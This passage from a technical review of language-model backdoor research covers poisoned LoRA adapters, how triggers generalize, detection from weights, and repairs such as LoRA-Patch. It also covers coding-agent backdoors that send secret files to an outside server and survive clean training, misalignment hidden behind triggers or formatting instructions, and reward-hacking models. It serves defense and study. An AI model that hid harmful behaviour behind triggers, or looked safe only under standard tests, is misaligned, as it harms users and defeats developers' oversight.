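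Phrases that were never in the training data also triggered the backdoor. The table shows how often different phrases made the small classifier label an injection harmless after training with 20 or 50 poisoned examples.

| Phrase before the injection | 20 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53% | 100% |
| A different RFC, with a section number | 26% | 96% |
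| An RFC without a section number | 20% | 90% |
| Another organization's standard, with a section number | 4% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 0% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% |

The adapter had learned to react to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. A tester who tried other organizations' standards would mostly have missed the backdoor. Testers also can't predict which part of a phrase will matter. In a small Llama model, the same training data produced a backdoor that responded to the common word "per" at the start of the phrase. A longer trigger made of everyday words did not generalize to any other category of phrase.

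### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Lelle tried to detect backdoored adapters by putting 21 phrases in front of known injections and checking whether any changed the verdict. This separated all 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones, even when the list left out the exact trigger, as long as it included other RFCs. With no RFCs on the list, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic. The backdoor was unreliable in the adapters it missed.

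A detector that uses only the adapter's weights does not need any phrases. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used singular value decomposition to measure the strength of each direction in the adapter's updates to four attention matrices in one late layer. A backdoor is often a simple rule, "if the trigger appears, do this", so much of an update's strength may lie in one direction.

Two of the statistics, the strongest direction's share of the total strength and the entropy, measure how concentrated an update is in a few directions. Entropy is higher when strength is spread more evenly. An update with strengths 8, 1 and 1 has a share of 80% and an entropy of 0.64, while one with strengths 4, 3 and 3 has a share of 40% and an entropy of 1.09. The other three statistics are the largest strength, the overall size of the update, and how heavy-tailed its entries are. Computing all five for each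 of four matrices gives 20 numbers, which go into a simple classifier.

The researchers trained a classifier for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per family. The classifiers made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters from each family, even though some of the backdoors came from data that was only 1% poisoned.

With zero misses out of 50, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. A bigger limitation is that the new backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set and had a simple payload, a word such as "HACKED". A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests could leave a different pattern. The researchers also assumed that the attacker does not try to hide from the detector.

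Lelle found that a single statistic computed from the weights separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the seven-billion-parameter version, it was only modestly better than guessing (an AUC of 0.65), because the random starting values affected the weights more than the poisoning did. Testing the adapters with phrases also worked on the larger model without adjustment.

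### Repairing an adapter the developer wants to keep

Someone who downloaded a useful adapter may prefer to repair it. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair that changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves the adapter and base weights unchanged.

In each of the last eight layers, the method finds a direction of length 1 from harmful and harmless requests, as the Safety Direction Adapter does. It does this once for the trusted base model and once with the adapter attached. Call these refusal directions b and c. The part of c that is perpendicular to b is

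o = c − (c·b)b

After scaling o to length 1, the patch changes each activation h to

h + 1.1b + 0.6o

If b = (1, 0) and c = (0.8, 0.6), then o is (0, 0.6) before scaling and (0, 1) after. An activation of (2, 3) becomes (3.1, 3.6). The patch mostly pushes the model toward the base model's way of refusing, whether or not a trigger is present.

The researchers tested five kinds of backdoor, each planted by poisoning 5% of the adapter's training data. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the trigger worked, averaged over the five backdoors.

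| Model | Math adapters, untreated | After clean fine-tuning | With LoRA-Patch | Common-sense adapters, untreated | With LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 78% | 39% | 74% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 73% | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 79% | 50% | 79% | 71% |

LoRA-Patch took about 15 seconds to prepare on Llama-3-8B and lowered math accuracy by one to two points on average. But between 39% and 71% of triggered attacks still worked, so it reduces the danger but is far from removing the backdoor. When Huo and colleagues trained the backdoored adapters to keep the base model's refusal directions, LoRA-Patch's average relative reduction in attack success fell from 56% to 22%.

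Fine-tuning the adapter on clean data did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. The training was brief, taking under a minute on Llama-3-8B, but clean data can also leave a backdoor in place for a more general reason.

### Why clean examples can miss a trigger

Suppose a model's tendency to answer harmfully depends on a score

s = u + w·t

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The effect of a training example on w is proportional to t. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so for them t is 0 and w does not change at all.

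If u = −3 and w = 6, the model answers harmfully 5% of the time without the trigger and 95% of the time with it. Training on clean refusals until u falls to −5 lowers the rate without the trigger to 0.7%, which would appear as an improvement on an ordinary test. With the trigger, the score is still positive, at +1, so the model answers harmfully 73% of the time.

Testing on random requests from real users would not help much. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger and 75% of such requests produce harm, a test of 500 requests would average 0.04 failures.

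In real models, many of the parameters involved in responding to the trigger also process ordinary text, so training on clean data disturbs the backdoor. How much it does so has to be measured experimentally.

### Backdoors that survive further training

The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write vulnerable code when a trigger was present. According to *Conditional misalignment*, such behavior could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail.

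The training in that study aimed to make the models safe. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) instead studied what happens when a developer unknowingly starts from a backdoored model and trains it for ordinary work. Their models were coding agents, which read files and run commands to fix software. A particular comment in the code triggered the agent to send a file of secrets to an outside server.

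The developer fine-tuned the model for 3,000 steps on clean records of successful repairs, then trained it for 150 steps with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the trigger worked on all 100 test inputs. The table shows how often it worked afterward. In the "strengthened" version, the attacker had given the model extra training before release to make the backdoor last.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
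|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most, but never all, of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. None of the models ran the harmful command on the 100 matching inputs that lacked the trigger.

Reinforcement learning sometimes made the backdoor stronger. When the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12% in the largest model, a difference that could be chance. In a separate experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, it rose from 51% to 70% in the seven-billion-parameter model, which is less likely to be chance. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused the increases. Reinforcement learning generally failed to remove the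 backdoor, perhaps because it changed the model very little. It used far fewer steps than fine-tuning and a peak learning rate one hundredth as high.

### Strength and compatibility

Two properties of the released model helped predict how much of the backdoor would survive fine-tuning. Strength measures how firmly the model links the trigger to the harmful action:

S = −log(L_bd + ε)

L_bd is the loss on triggered inputs paired with the harmful action, and ε is a tiny constant. A lower loss gives a higher S.

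Compatibility measures whether clean training tends to preserve the backdoor or erode it. Let G_bd be the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl the gradient of the clean loss. One small step of clean training with learning rate η changes the backdoor loss to approximately

L_bd − η(G_bd · G_cl)

and compatibility is C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖. Suppose G_bd = (2, 0) and G_cl = (−1, 3). Then C is −1, and with η = 0.1 a clean step raises the backdoor loss by 0.2, which weakens the backdoor. If G_cl is (0.5, 3) instead, C is 0.5 and the same step lowers the loss by 0.1. Clean training then strengthens the backdoor. The trigger parameter w in the earlier example corresponds to C = 0, where clean training has no effect either way.

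Zhan and colleagues made many versions of one model that differed in either backdoor strength or compatibility, with the other held roughly constant. Among versions with similar compatibility, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Backdoors with higher compatibility also tended to survive better, though the trend was less smooth. In all three models in the table, the attacker's extra training raised strength and turned compatibility from negative to slightly positive.

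A developer cannot calculate either measure without knowing the trigger. The measures are useful in practice because they show that an attacker can deliberately make a backdoor more persistent, so results for ordinary backdoors understate what a careful attacker could achieve.

More clean training can help if the data is new. A further 3,100 steps on the same records lowered the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the seven-billion-parameter model only from 20% to 17%. Training for 3,100 steps on records the model had not seen, starting from a point near the end of that run, lowered it to 2%. Unlike the old records, the new ones also showed failed repairs, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

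These attacks were not always stealthy. The share of test problems that the largest model could solve fell from 34% to 7% after the backdoor was planted, which most developers would notice. The seven-billion-parameter model could solve none of the problems beforehand, so its score could not fall.

### Misalignment behind ordinary prompts

A model can learn to behave harmfully only when a trigger is present, even if no attacker planted the trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

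Mixing ordinary chat into the insecure code mainly hid the misalignment. The GPT-4o models trained on these mixtures had looked safe on the standard questions. When the researchers told them to format each answer as a Python string, the misalignment rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code in the training data and still 22.3% with only 20%.

Clean training afterward worked much better. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, the rate with the Python instruction was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. In a larger test in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. Misalignment disappeared in chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training used chat-like prompts, so it probably had less effect on the models' behavior elsewhere.

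A mixture of good and bad data may not be necessary. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on harmful advice alone. Every training request included an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions, first without that instruction and then with it.

| Model | Medical advice | Financial advice | Extreme-sports advice |
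|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0% → 22.8% | 16.3% → 40.0% | 2.5% → 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% → 13.0% | 13.8% → 21.3% | 1.3% → 8.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0% → 12.2% | 6.3% → 32.5% | 2.5% → 26.3% |

Training on the medical advice without the tags gave rates of 9.5% to 23.5%, so a standard test missed nearly all of the harm when the tags were used. It missed less after training on financial advice. Saxena suggests this is because ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge. Rewording the instruction only cut the rate in the Qwen model from 21.8% to between 10% and 11%, so the trigger did not require the exact wording.

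This seems to conflict with Clarke and colleagues' finding that their model needed clean examples before it would link the German answers to a name. The difference may be because Saxena's instruction also changed how every answer began. The model writes an opening tag that appears almost only in the harmful data, which makes the link easy to learn.

### Triggers left behind by inoculation

After inoculation prompting, the training instruction can still bring back the bad behavior, and so can prompts that barely resemble it. *Conditional misalignment* reports a test in which GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterward, harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also brought out misaligned answers, but not in the original model or one trained on secure code.

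A second test mixed 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. When the prompt used the same answer format as those pairs, a model trained without inoculation said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. Training with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character brought this close to zero in most runs. But the rate was nearly 100% when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters produced the behavior at a substantial rate.

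Two changes to the training data weakened these triggers. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of questions under the inoculation prompt when another model had written the training answers, and to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning.

An inoculation adapter should leave fewer triggers, because a set of weights sets off the bad behavior during training, and users cannot type weights into a prompt. Riché and colleagues checked this in three of their setups, using system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared a keyword with it, or mentioned the subject of the training data.

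| Method | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | Strong ones in all three setups |
| Plain inoculation adapter | None |
| Gate on the inoculation adapter | Weak ones in one setup |
| Gates on both adapters | Clearly visible ones in two setups, still weaker than with the prompt |

The gates may create triggers because they turn the inoculation adapter down on some kinds of text. The task adapter then has to learn more of the bad behavior on that text, and may tie it to that kind of text.

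The researchers also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model, then tested all the models on the prompts that had produced the most harm from any of them. These prompts did not make the models trained with the plain adapter or the single-gate version significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, since an auditor, like a person, can miss a trigger.

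### How to show that a backdoor is gone

The best way to confirm that deleting an adapter removed its backdoor is to check that the remaining weights match the original model bit for bit. In every other case, the developer has to test the model's behavior with the trigger present.

A phrase can change a model's answers without being a backdoor, so the test needs a comparison. Riché and colleagues propose

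backdoor strength = [H(P, trained) − H(N, trained)] − [H(P, original) − H(N, original)]

where H is the rate of harmful answers, P is the suspected trigger and N is a neutral prompt. Suppose P raises the repaired model's rate from 3% to 40% and the original model's from 2% to 5%. The backdoor strength is 37 − 3 = 34 points. If P raised the repaired model's rate only from 3% to 6%, it would be zero. A model trained on clean data makes a useful second comparison, because fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals too.

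The trigger in a real attack is usually unknown, so to find out whether a design isolates backdoors, researchers should plant one themselves. In the forged-prescription case, they would put a known phrase into the 50 bad requests and train one model on that set and another on the corrected version. They would then carry out the removal step, such as deleting GRAFT's second adapter or taking off the temporary harmful one, and test both models on:

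- harmful requests with the exact phrase, both about prescriptions and about other subjects;
- the same requests with reworded or related phrases, since Lelle's backdoor responded to many of them;
- the same requests without any phrase, to measure the ordinary residue.

To show that the true rate of harmful answers to triggered requests is below about 1%, the researchers would need to test 300 such requests and get no harmful answers. They would also need several training runs, because some backdoors in these studies varied a lot from run to run.

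Even with a zero rate, the backdoor could be suppressed rather than gone. To check, the researchers could briefly train the repaired and clean models on a few triggered harmful examples and compare how quickly each learns the backdoor. If the repaired model learns it no faster than the clean one, there is probably little of it left. Shilov and colleagues used relearning speed in this way to check whether knowledge of biology was gone.

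The whole test should then be repeated with an attacker who knows the design, since both LoRA-Patch and clean fine-tuning did much worse against backdoors built to survive them. Even a good result would apply only to the design and the kinds of trigger tested. It could not rule out an unknown backdoor in a particular merged model, so the developer's safest option is still to restart from the saved base weights.
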